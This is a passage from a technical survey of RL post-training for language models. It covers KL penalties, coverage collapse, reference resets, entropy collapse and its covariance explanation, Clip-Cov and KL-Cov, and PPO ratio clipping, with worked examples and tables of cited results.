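With a learning rate of 0.2 and odds near 5 to 3, the excess halves about every 15 steps at β = 0.5 and about every 7,400 steps at β = 0.001. The rate also depends on B's probability, so the correction is slowest when B has almost vanished. On the earlier hard prompt with very many wrong answers, training without a penalty reached odds of 2,700 to 1 in a little over 200 units of time. Even if no wrong answers remained to push the odds further, a penalty with β = 0.001 would take about 225,000 units of time to bring them back to 2 to 1.

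### The coverage collapse theorem

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a similar drift can reduce the probability of the best answer to nearly zero. They measure this with coverage, the expected number of samples needed to get a best answer, averaged over prompts. For a single prompt, coverage is 1 divided by the probability of giving a best answer, so lower is better. The theorem applies to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient without clipping or sample reuse.

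The proof constructs one prompt for each target accuracy ε ≤ 1/64. The best answer has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 1/6. A second answer has a slightly lower reward of 1 − 3ε but a higher reference probability of 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is split equally among 1/ε (rounded up) wrong answers with a reward of 0. The reference model's coverage is therefore 6, so a handful of samples would probably include the best answer. Each answer has its own logit, the gradients are exact, the learning rate α is constant and at most 0.2, and β can be any nonnegative number.

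Suppose that from step T onward the policy's mean reward always stays within ε of the maximum. The theorem then makes three claims, where k = 1/(4√ε):

- At some step before T, the probability of the best answer is between e^(−k)/3 and 7e^(−k).
- The mean reward rises at every step until then.
- T is at least e^k / (630 · α · √ε). Without a penalty, the bound is much larger, at 2/(315α) · exp( 1/(16ε) ).

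The table evaluates these bounds for a learning rate of 0.2. Its second column is explained below.

| ε | Largest β that allows this accuracy | Best answer's probability falls below | Minimum steps, with penalty | Minimum steps, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.022 | no useful bound | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 0.0022 | 0.26% | 681 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 0.00022 | 1 in 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁰ | more than 10²⁶⁹ |

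The theorem applies at any penalty strength β, but only if the policy eventually stays within ε of the best reward. Huang and colleagues prove that this requires β to be at most 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε. Under a stronger penalty, the optimum itself falls short of that target, so the theorem doesn't show that the best answer collapses. The theorem also guarantees almost nothing at an accuracy of 1%, so its exponential bounds matter only when training must distinguish very small differences in reward.

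The collapse starts with the drift from the running example. At first the mean reward is about 0.5, so both good answers have an advantage of about 0.5, but the second-best answer's logit rises twice as fast because that answer is twice as likely. As on the earlier hard prompt, the second-best answer's weight must grow enormously before it displaces the many wrong answers, and by then it has far outgrown the best answer's. After that, the best answer's advantage is only about 3ε, and the gradient on its logit is very small because it multiplies that advantage by the answer's tiny probability.

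The penalty acts late for two reasons. First, β has to be small to permit the required accuracy, and the correction grows only with the logarithm of the lost probability. At ε = 0.001, an answer that has become a thousand times less likely than under the reference model gains at most 0.015 in penalized reward, compared with the advantage of about 0.5 that drives the early drift. Second, the gradient multiplies the correction by the answer's own probability, so the force on the logit is roughly β · π(y) · log( ref(y)/π(y) ), which approaches zero as π(y) does. Huang and colleagues accordingly find that the restoring force becomes significant only after coverage has become exponentially worse.

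### Coverage and diversity

A policy can have excellent coverage but very little diversity, because coverage depends on the total probability of the best answers, not on how it is divided among them. The lopsided policy from earlier gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Its coverage is 1.03, better than the reference model's 1.25, even though B has lost most of its probability.

With a 0-or-1 reward, coverage collapse can't occur in the theorem's idealized setting of one prompt and exact gradients if the steps are small enough. The objective J starts at the reference model's success probability because the initial KL divergence is zero. Gradient ascent with small steps never lowers J, and the policy's success probability is always at least J, so the success probability never falls below the reference model's. The theorem depends on graded rewards, specifically on a common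 answer that is almost as good as the best one, so that losing the best answer lowers the reward by at most 3ε.

The theorem is therefore a worst-case result about losing the best answer and does not measure diversity in language models. Because their construction is so simple, Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse to persist with sampling noise and more complex policies. This is plausible, but the paper contains no language-model experiments. The result is relevant here mainly because coverage collapse and excess concentration share a cause. In both, the gradient favors the more likely of two good answers before the penalty has much effect.

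### What the convergence rates imply

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the ordinary gradient converges at a 1/t rate and no faster without regularization, but that with an entropy bonus the gap to the regularized optimum shrinks exponentially. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy, so the result is closely related to the KL-regularized objective. Convergence results like this one can make regularization look like a quick remedy.

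The exponential rate can still be extremely slow. At each step, the proof guarantees only that the remaining error in the logits shrinks by a factor of

1 − α · β · (probability of the least likely answer).

Huang and colleagues use a similar recursion for a general reference model. If the least likely answer has a probability of 1%, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.001, the guaranteed reduction is 2 parts in a million per step, or 0.06% over 300 steps. A language model has an enormous number of possible answers, most with probabilities far below 1%, so the bound is too weak to be useful for a run of a few hundred steps. It is also a worst-case bound, and the running example shows that errors among common answers can disappear much sooner when β is large.

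Mei and colleagues also show that the number of steps needed depends strongly on the starting policy. They trained a policy without regularization on three answers with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best answer started at 5% probability and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped those two probabilities, the policy first moved toward the second-best answer and needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. A run of a few hundred steps would have ended on the second-best answer, and the problem would have been hard to notice because the reward was rising.

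One proposed remedy is to train with an entropy bonus first and then remove it. The first stage makes the best answer the most likely one, so the second stage no longer depends on a favorable starting policy. However, the bound on the length of the first stage grows like exp(1/τ), where τ is the weight of the bonus. This factor is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and more than 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01.

The theory is even less favorable for problems with a sequence of decisions. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct such problems and prove that the ordinary policy gradient can take exponentially many steps to converge, even with exact gradients and a favorable starting policy. Huang and colleagues' exponential bound doesn't require a sequence of decisions, so the difficulty can arise even when a policy chooses among whole answers.

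Natural policy gradient has a much better rate. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, prove that it needs on the order of 1/(αβ) · log(1/ε) steps, nearly independently of the number of possible answers. For one prompt and a KL penalty, the corresponding update is

new(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − αβ) · ref(y)^(αβ) · exp( α · r(y) ).

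If training starts at the reference model, the policy after n steps is exactly the KL-regularized optimum for a larger coefficient, β / (1 − (1 − αβ)ⁿ). In the running example, stopping when the log-ratios have moved halfway to their optimal values gives the optimum for β = 1 instead of β = 0.5. A and B keep their 5 to 3 odds at every step.

Natural gradient can also converge slowly when β is small. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.001, it needs about 3,500 steps to halve its error. But a policy stopped after 300 steps would have no excess concentration at equal reward, so slow convergence alone doesn't explain the narrowing among tied answers.

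These guarantees assume exact policy evaluation. Cen and colleagues also analyze inexact evaluation and find that the algorithm converges only to within an error proportional to the evaluation error. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends the fast rate to policies with shared linear features, again up to an approximation error.

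### Stopping early

Early stopping limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, which is useful when the penalty is too weak to do so. Under exact gradient ascent with small steps, J never falls below its starting value, so

KL(π, ref) ≤ (gain in mean reward)/β.

With β = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty permits a divergence of up to 1,000, which is too large to constrain the policy in practice. The number of training steps then matters more than the penalty. Without a penalty, the odds of A to B only grow during training, so stopping earlier always leaves them closer to 5 to 3.

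But with a penalty, stopping earlier does not always reduce excess concentration, because the odds rise and then fall. At β = 0.05, the odds are about 2.1 at time 8 and about 2.0 at time 130, while the mean reward increases from 0.93 to 0.99. Stopping at time 8 would therefore lower the reward without improving the balance between A and B. Stopping near time 36, when the odds peak, would produce the most uneven split.

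With the ordinary gradient, the stopped policy is usually not the optimum for any β, so early stopping isn't equivalent to a stronger penalty. The policy's leftover wrong answers raise its total entropy, while drift among its correct answers lowers it. Because these errors partly cancel, a stopped run can look broad enough when its total entropy is compared with that of the optimum for its training β, even though its correct answers have become too concentrated. Developers who use a learned reward model have a separate reason to stop early, since the policy can begin to exploit the reward model's errors.

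### Resetting the reference model

Huang and colleagues propose Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), which keeps the KL penalty strong but periodically replaces the reference policy with the latest policy. Each round has a nearby target, so a strong penalty can keep the policy in a region where the gradient remains informative. Updating the reference allows the small improvements from each round to add up.

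If every round reached its optimum exactly, the policy after n rounds would be

πₙ(y) ∝ ref(y) · exp( n · r(y)/β ),

where ref is the original reference model. This is the KL-regularized optimum for β/n. With β = 0.5, the first round of the running example would end with C at 3.3% and the second with C at 0.46%, the optimum for β = 0.25. A and B would keep their original odds throughout, and the best answers would never become less likely.

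The main guarantee allows for errors in each round. Let C₀ be the reference model's coverage and N the number of rounds. If each round ends within a KL divergence of 1/(64 · C₀ · N² · log(eN)) from its target, the final policy's reward is within β · log(2C₀)/N of the maximum. For most prompts, every round's policy also gives a best answer at least half as often as the reference model does. With C₀ = 6 and N = 100, this coverage result holds for at least 79% of prompts, and the permitted KL error is about 5 in 100 million.

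This accuracy is hard to achieve, but Huang and colleagues prove that several algorithms can achieve it in a simplified model. They assume that the policy adjusts only the weights on fixed features, as if all but the final layer of a pretrained network were frozen, and that the reward is linear in the same features. Under these assumptions, the total number of gradient steps for a version of PPO without clipping grows roughly as C₀/ε³ instead of exponentially. They prove similar guarantees for methods that fit log-ratios to rewards by least squares, including a close variant of the method used to train the Kimi language models.

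Their only experiment is a small simulation with exact gradients. It has one answer with a reward of 1, another with 0.8, and 100 wrong answers. They made the gap between the two good answers larger and the best answer rarer than in the theorem, to make the collapse easier to see. With a fixed reference and β of about 0.042, training first reached a mean reward of 0.99 at step 7,364. With β of about 1.28 and a reset every 100 steps, it took 2,911 steps, and with a reset every 10 steps it took 520. This supports the claim that resets can speed up training, but the simulation doesn't test resets with sampled answers or shared parameters.

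However, resets may change the odds between equally good answers. If a round ends before reaching its optimum, the drifted policy becomes the next reference. In the running example at β = 0.5, after a reset at time 6 the penalty would pull the odds of A to B toward 1.80 instead of 1.67. The next round would push the odds up again for the same reason as the first.

Resetting the reference after every gradient step removes the penalty, because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero when the policy equals its reference. This matters because developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, as Huang and colleagues note. The guarantee, however, requires solving each round accurately before resetting.

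Resets also change the policy that training is meant to reach. Five exact rounds at β = 0.05 end at the optimum for β = 0.01. If two answers start equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1, the odds favoring the higher-reward answer are about 7 to 1 after one round and about 22,000 to 1 after five. A policy trained with resets can therefore be much narrower than the optimum for its stated β without any optimization error. For a fair comparison, researchers need to account for the number of resets or match the mean reward.

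Developers have reset the reference policy during language-model training for practical reasons. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can dominate the loss during long runs and make policy updates smaller. To address this, it periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimizer state. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refreshes the reference while training a model to shorten its reasoning, so that the model doesn't suddenly learn to stop too soon.

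*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two procedures in its RLHF experiments. One resets the reference after each stage, and the other keeps the original reference but reduces the KL coefficient from β to β/i in stage i. Both have the same optimum at every stage if the earlier stages converged. Reducing β worked better than keeping it fixed, but not as well as resetting the reference. The paper attributes the difference to the reset penalty, which keeps the policy near a region where the reward model is reliable.

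Whatever the cause, at least some of those runs must have missed the shared optimum, or the two procedures would have given the same result. But the experiment compares rewards, so it doesn't show whether the policies that missed the optimum were too narrow or too broad.

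## Entropy in training runs and the covariance explanation

In the three-answer example, we could follow each answer's probability. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so studies of training runs track entropy per token instead. During RLVR, this entropy often falls almost to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the collapse in many models and explained it with a formula based on covariance.

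### Entropy and accuracy in 11 models

Cui and colleagues used GRPO and similar algorithms to train 11 base models on math and coding problems with checkable answers. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math) and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training used eight answers per prompt and skipped prompts where all eight passed or all eight failed.

Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and then declined slowly toward zero, while accuracy rose quickly and leveled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

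Accuracy on the validation problems closely followed the formula

accuracy = −a · exp(H) + b,

where H is the entropy per token and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Using constants fitted to the first 36 training steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. At zero entropy the formula gives an accuracy of b − a, which they interpret as a ceiling on what training can achieve.

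Cui and colleagues describe the policy as trading entropy for performance, but a fitted curve can't show that losing entropy causes the gain. A perfect optimizer would produce a similar curve. In the running example with answers A, B and C, the KL-regularized optimum's entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.66 as its mean reward rises from 0.8 to 1, because probability moves away from the wrong answer. Cui and colleagues note that experiments with other models or off-policy data found different entropy patterns, so they don't claim that the relationship is universal.

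### What the optimum's entropy would be

These runs had a KL coefficient of zero, so they have no finite-β optimum to compare against, and their entropy curves alone can't show that the policies are too concentrated. The policies have to be compared with the limit of the optimum as β goes to zero, where correct solutions keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) report figures that allow a rough estimate of that limit's entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO, also without a KL penalty. The model's entropy fell from 0.366 per token to 0.018 after a run with four updates per batch.

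Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and the reference model solves the problem once in eight tries. The entropy of the limit is the average of −log ref(y) over the correct solutions, minus log 8 ≈ 2.1. If correct solutions are as improbable per token as the reference model's answers in general, that average is 183 and the limit's entropy is about 0.36 per token, almost the same as before training. For the limit's entropy to be 0.018 per token, the average of −log ref(y) per token would have to be about 16 times smaller for correct solutions than for answers in general.

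Correct solutions are probably more predictable than average. Jin and colleagues found that the base model generally gave correct solutions higher per-token probabilities than incorrect ones, and some of a base model's entropy may come from rambling wrong answers. But it would be surprising if this explained a 16-fold difference in entropy, so a difference that large is a good reason to suspect excess concentration.

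### The covariance theorem

Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy with a result they adapted from a 2025 blog post by Jiacai Liu. Take one prefix and a softmax policy with a logit θ(y) for each possible next token y. If an update changes each logit by a small amount Δθ(y), each probability changes by

Δπ(y) ≈ π(y) · ( Δθ(y) − m ),

where m is the policy's average of Δθ. Entropy is −Σ π(y) · log π(y). Because the probability changes sum to zero, the change in entropy is

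ΔH ≈ −Σ Δπ(y) · log π(y) = −Σ π(y) · ( Δθ(y) − m ) · log π(y).

The last sum is the covariance between log-probability and logit change, so

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(y), Δθ(y) ).

Entropy falls when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones.

The logit changes depend on the training method. The ordinary policy gradient changes each logit by the learning rate α times the token's probability times its advantage, as before, and natural policy gradient drops the probability factor. This gives

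ordinary gradient: ΔH ≈ −α · Cov( log π(y), π(y) · adv(y) ),

natural gradient: ΔH ≈ −α · Cov( log π(y), adv(y) ).

For example, suppose a policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.90, and only one answer is correct. The table shows how fast the entropy initially changes per unit of learning rate, depending on which answer is correct.

| Probability of the correct answer | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
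|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.081 | −0.232 |
| 0.3 | +0.057 | +0.092 |
| 0.1 | +0.024 | +0.141 |

Reinforcing the common answer lowers entropy, and reinforcing either of the others raises it. Under natural gradient with one correct answer, entropy H rises whenever that answer's probability is below exp(−H), which starts at 0.41 in this example. The rise is temporary. If the rarest answer is correct, entropy rises from 0.90 to a peak of 1.06, when that answer's probability reaches 35%, then falls to zero as its probability approaches 1.

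Natural gradient moves the policy through the KL-regularized optima for decreasing β, so the policy is never more concentrated than the corresponding optimum, even though its covariance is positive along most of the path. A positive covariance therefore explains why entropy is falling, but it isn't enough to determine whether entropy has fallen too far.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) proves that if we divide the tokens into two groups, the covariance splits exactly into a part within each group and a part for probability moving between them. We can apply the same split to correct and wrong answers. With a 0-or-1 reward, the KL-regularized optimum keeps the odds within each group fixed, so any entropy lost among correct answers is excess concentration.

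In the running example, natural gradient at first loses entropy only by moving probability away from C. Under the ordinary gradient, about 12% of the initial entropy loss comes from A gaining probability relative to B. This share rises to about 76% by training time 108, when the mean reward is 0.994. The slow decline in entropy late in a run may therefore contain much more excess concentration than the steep early drop, although on hard prompts the odds between correct answers can become very uneven much earlier.

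### Tests of the theorem

Cui and colleagues tested the ordinary-gradient version by training Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with one update per batch, so no samples came from an older policy. They treated each whole answer as a single action, computed the covariance within each prompt's group of answers, and plotted it beside the rate at which entropy fell. Both were high early in training and then declined. The covariance stayed positive throughout, as it must for entropy to keep falling, and was larger on easier prompts.

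The abstract describes the match as exact, but the evidence is that two curves have similar shapes. Both decline as training slows down, as would many other quantities in a training run.

Jin and colleagues made a stricter comparison by rerunning Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five settings and computing the Spearman correlation between the covariance and the fall in entropy, for both the ordinary and natural gradient. This correlation measures whether steps with a larger covariance also tend to have a larger fall in entropy. The correlations were generally small. Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimizer is responsible, because the theorem assumes plain gradient steps, while they trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using its past gradients.

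This explanation is plausible because Adam divides each gradient by its own size. In the running example, a plain gradient step raises A's logit more than B's, but with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each logit, Adam's first step would raise both by the same amount. Jin and colleagues did not test the explanation by changing the optimizer, however, and noise could also weaken the correlations. Because each step uses different prompts, a covariance that tracks the long decline in entropy might still fail to predict the change from one step to the next. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the numerical precision of the training software as another influence that the formula omits.

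The first version of the theorem, which uses the logit changes themselves, holds for small updates from any optimizer because entropy at a fixed prefix depends only on the logits. The weak correlations therefore don't refute it. The uncertain step is replacing the logit changes with advantages. A researcher could test that step by recording the logits at a fixed set of prefixes before and after one update, then comparing the entropy change predicted from the measured logit changes with the one predicted from the advantages.

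Other researchers have revised the theory. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives bounds on the entropy change without assuming a separate parameter for each logit. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* starts from the effect of a single logit update on entropy and extends the result to GRPO. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions In RLVR* identifies four factors that determine a token's effect on entropy and argues that existing methods adjust only one or two of them.

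### Tokens with extreme covariance

To find out which tokens contribute most, Cui and colleagues scored every sampled token with a measure based on the natural-gradient formula. A token's score is the product of two differences: its log-probability minus the batch average log-probability, and its advantage minus the batch average advantage. The first two columns of the table give their results for Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step. The last column is each group's share multiplied by its mean.

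| Tokens, ranked by score | Mean score | Contribution to the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 | 0.006 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 | 0.028 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 | 0.070 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| All | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The top 0.2% of tokens contribute about twice the overall mean, and negative scores elsewhere cancel most of the positive ones. Entropy therefore changes by the small difference between large opposing effects, which helps explain why changing the updates for a few tokens can change the whole entropy curve.

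The extreme scores probably don't belong to likely tokens with high advantages, which is how Cui and colleagues mostly describe high covariance. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so no token's log-probability can exceed the batch average by more than the average of −log π, which is about the policy's entropy per token. With eight answers per prompt, GRPO's advantage can't exceed about 2.6. If the entropy was near the 0.37 that Jin and colleagues measured for a similar model, the highest score for a likely token in a correct answer would be about 1.

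Scores of 3 or more must then come from unlikely tokens in answers with below-average rewards. For example, a token with a probability of 1% and an advantage of −1 has a score of about 4.2. Training makes such a token even less likely and moves most of its lost probability to tokens that were already likely. The same effect causes most of the drift between A and B in the running example.

Jin and colleagues attribute entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Training only on tokens with nonnegative advantages ended at an entropy of 0.015, compared with 0.884 for training only on tokens with nonpositive advantages. This is compatible with the extreme scores, because most tokens in failed answers are common, and making common tokens less likely raises entropy. However, total entropy can't be used to tell which updates change the odds between correct answers.

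### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues used the scores to design two methods that limit the loss of entropy. Clip-Cov randomly picks 2 in every 10,000 tokens from those with scores between 1 and 5 and removes them from the gradient. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest scores. The penalty is on the divergence between the current policy and the policy that generated the batch, not the reference model. KL-Cov penalized 0.2% of tokens for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model.

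They tested both methods on Qwen2.5 models with eight updates per batch. One of the baselines was Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit of PPO's clipping interval. The table gives average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The largest gains came from the 32B model on the AIME competition. KL-Cov raised its accuracy from 21.8% to 36.8% on the 2024 problems and from 16.2% to 30.8% on the 2025 problems. When entropy under GRPO had leveled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high.

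More familiar remedies did not work as well. An entropy bonus had little effect at weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 and made entropy explode at 0.01. At 0.005 it stabilized entropy but did not improve accuracy over the other baselines. A KL penalty toward the reference model also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy.

The optimum can't easily explain that loss. Even at β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of success on each training prompt are about 22,000 times the reference model's, so it would almost always succeed on any prompt that the reference model solves reasonably often. Unless β was much larger, the penalty probably slowed training or made the trained policy generalize worse. Stable entropy in these runs is therefore not evidence that the policy was close to the KL-regularized optimum.

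Jin and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a simpler one, Rand-Pos-Clip, which removes the same share of tokens from the gradient as Clip-Cov but picks them at random from those with positive advantages. The table shows average single-try accuracy on five math benchmarks and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries.

| Policy | Entropy per token | One try | 64 tries | 64 tries, MATH500 only |
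|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% | 95.6% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 90.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 95.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 93.6% |
| Rand-Pos-Clip | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 93.8% |

Clip-Cov did not improve single-try accuracy here, and KL-Cov lowered it, so the gains in the first set of experiments may not hold for other models and settings. Choosing tokens by covariance still preserved more entropy than choosing them at random, and Clip-Cov solved more problems in 64 tries.

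These results are stronger evidence of excess concentration than the entropy curves. GRPO and Clip-Cov reached the same single-try accuracy, but Clip-Cov's policy had almost 12 times as much entropy, so GRPO's policy was narrower than that accuracy required. After training with GRPO, the model also solved fewer MATH500 problems in 64 tries than the reference model did, a drop we would not expect from the optimum. But MATH500 consists of test problems, so part of the drop could be a failure to generalize.

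Jin and colleagues found that entropy tracked the diversity of the model's answers during training. They measured diversity as the share of word sequences that were distinct, and the rank correlation between this share and entropy averaged 0.88 over four runs. This supports using entropy per token as a rough measure of diversity, at least within one model and training set.

### Entropy as a target

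Accuracy can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues showed this with an entropy bonus whose weight increased whenever entropy fell below its value before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that value, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of ordinary GRPO. The fitted formula describes runs without such intervention, so the result doesn't contradict it, but it shows that the formula's accuracy ceiling at zero entropy is not a general limit on reinforcement learning.

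High accuracy did not require high entropy either. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) proposes adding an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploration. When Jin and colleagues tried this, entropy fell to 0.017, slightly below that of ordinary GRPO, but average single-try accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 45.4% for the run that held entropy near its starting value. Cui and colleagues also found no relationship between performance and the level at which their methods held entropy.

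Lei and Baehr (2026), in *A Comparative Theoretical Analysis Of Entropy Control Methods In Reinforcement Learning*, argue that covariance-based control has a theoretical advantage over an entropy bonus. They say that an entropy bonus affects every token and permanently biases training toward a suboptimal policy, while covariance-based methods affect only a few tokens and their bias disappears if the developer gradually reduces the regularization to zero. However, reducing an entropy bonus to zero would also remove its bias. Without a KL penalty, every policy that always succeeds is optimal, so a method can be unbiased in this sense and the policy can still stop producing most of the correct answers.

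*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares the two covariance methods with several alternatives at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and neither covariance method leads consistently. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy on five benchmarks for the smaller model (27.75%), and KL-Cov had the highest for the larger one (35.72%). DAPO, a GRPO variant that includes Clip-Higher, had the best MATH500 accuracy for the larger model when the model always chose the most likely token, but KL-Cov solved more problems when given 64 tries per problem (94.0% compared with 92.6%). None of these rankings matched the methods' ranking by entropy. Another method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71.0% on MATH500.

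*Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* offers a possible reason for such mixed results. It argues that the effect of entropy on performance depends on how much the distributions of successful and failed answers differ. Its method adjusts entropy control during training accordingly.

Keeping entropy up does not guarantee a stable run, either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, recommends Clip-Cov but notes that it does not hold entropy at a fixed target. Entropy still varies with the task, the model, the variation in rewards and the learning rate. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the larger model's MATH500 accuracy under Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the model almost stopped giving a final answer in the required format. Because nearly every answer failed,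 most batches had no differences in reward to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to remove, so the run never recovered.

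## PPO ratio clipping and low-probability tokens

The covariance formula describes an update that uses every sampled token. Ratio clipping in PPO and GRPO drops some of these tokens from the gradient, mostly low-probability ones. Clipping therefore affects entropy regardless of what the reward favors. Researchers have isolated this effect by training models on random rewards, for which the KL-regularized optimum is the reference model.

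### The clipped objective

If adv is a sampled token's advantage and ratio is its new probability divided by its old one, the token contributes

min( ratio · adv, clip(ratio) · adv )

to the objective, where clip(ratio) moves any ratio outside a set interval to the nearest end of it. The usual interval is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the advantage is 1 and the ratio has risen to 1.3. The unclipped and clipped terms are 1.3 and 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. A small change in the ratio doesn't alter this value, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −1 at the same ratio, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.3, which depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the token's probability back down.

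| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the token | Raises the token | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Lowers the token | Lowers the token |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its advantage is positive and its probability ratio is above the upper bound, or when its advantage is negative and its ratio is below the lower bound. Every ratio is 1 on the first update of a batch, so clipping can take effect only when training makes several updates per batch.

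Clipping removes a token's gradient, but it doesn't limit how far the token's probability ratio can move. An update that starts with a ratio of 1.19 can end well above 1.2, and the clipped token then contributes no gradient to bring the ratio back down. Updates for other tokens can push the ratio further because they change the same parameters, and so can the momentum in an optimizer such as Adam.

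The bounds also move with the policy, because PPO computes each new batch's ratios relative to the latest policy, not the reference model. If training reinforced a token in every batch and stopped exactly at a ratio of 1.2, the token's probability would rise from 0.01 to above 0.5 in 22 batches. The probability of a whole answer can change much faster than that of a single token. If each of an answer's 500 tokens becomes just 1% more likely, the answer becomes about 145 times as likely, though no token comes near a bound.

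### Which tokens reach the bounds

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a token with a probability of 0.01 to one with a probability of 0.9. With the usual interval, the rare token loses its gradient once its probability rises above 0.012. The common token's probability would have to rise above 1.08, which is impossible, so it can approach certainty without losing its gradient. The upper bound has no effect on any token that starts with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

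The table shows how far a token's logit must move to reach each bound if the other logits stay fixed.

| Starting probability | Upper bound | Logit change | Lower bound | Logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | +0.18 | 0.008 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.41 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | +1.79 | 0.64 | −0.81 |
| 0.9 | none | none | 0.72 | −1.25 |

A single sampled update also changes the log-probability of a rare token more than that of a common one. In a softmax policy with one logit per token, the change for a 1% token is at least about 100 times as large as for a 90% token with the same advantage. The probability ratios of rare tokens therefore reach both clipping bounds much sooner.

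Yu and colleagues conclude that the upper bound limits probability increases for unlikely tokens that the policy needs for exploration. But they compare absolute probabilities, which makes the bound look more uneven than it is. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies the probabilities of equally good answers by the same factor, and the cap on the ratio is the same for each of them. If two correct tokens rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.01 to 0.012, the odds between them would stay at 50 to 1.

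The bias arises because the clipping bound limits rare correct tokens more than common ones. A common correct token appears in most batches, so it can gain a little each time without reaching the bound. A rare one appears in few batches, so its average growth depends on large gains in those batches, and the bound limits those gains.

### How clipping changes entropy

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy change from one small update into a part due to the reward and a part due to each bound. They derive the split for both the ordinary and the natural policy gradient. The natural-gradient version is simpler. For a single prefix, define the excess surprise of token y as

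s(y) = −log π(y) − H,

where H is the policy's entropy at that prefix. Excess surprise is positive for tokens with a probability below exp(−H) and negative for tokens above it. Apart from a factor for how often training visits the prefix, the entropy change is

ΔH ≈ α · ( reward term + lower-clip term − upper-clip term ),

where α is the learning rate and the terms are averages over the current policy:

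- The reward term is the average of adv · s(y) over all tokens. It equals the negative covariance from the earlier theorem.
- The lower-clip term is the average of −adv · s(y), counting only tokens with a negative advantage and a ratio below the lower bound.
- The upper-clip term is the average of adv · s(y), counting only tokens with a positive advantage and a ratio above the upper bound.

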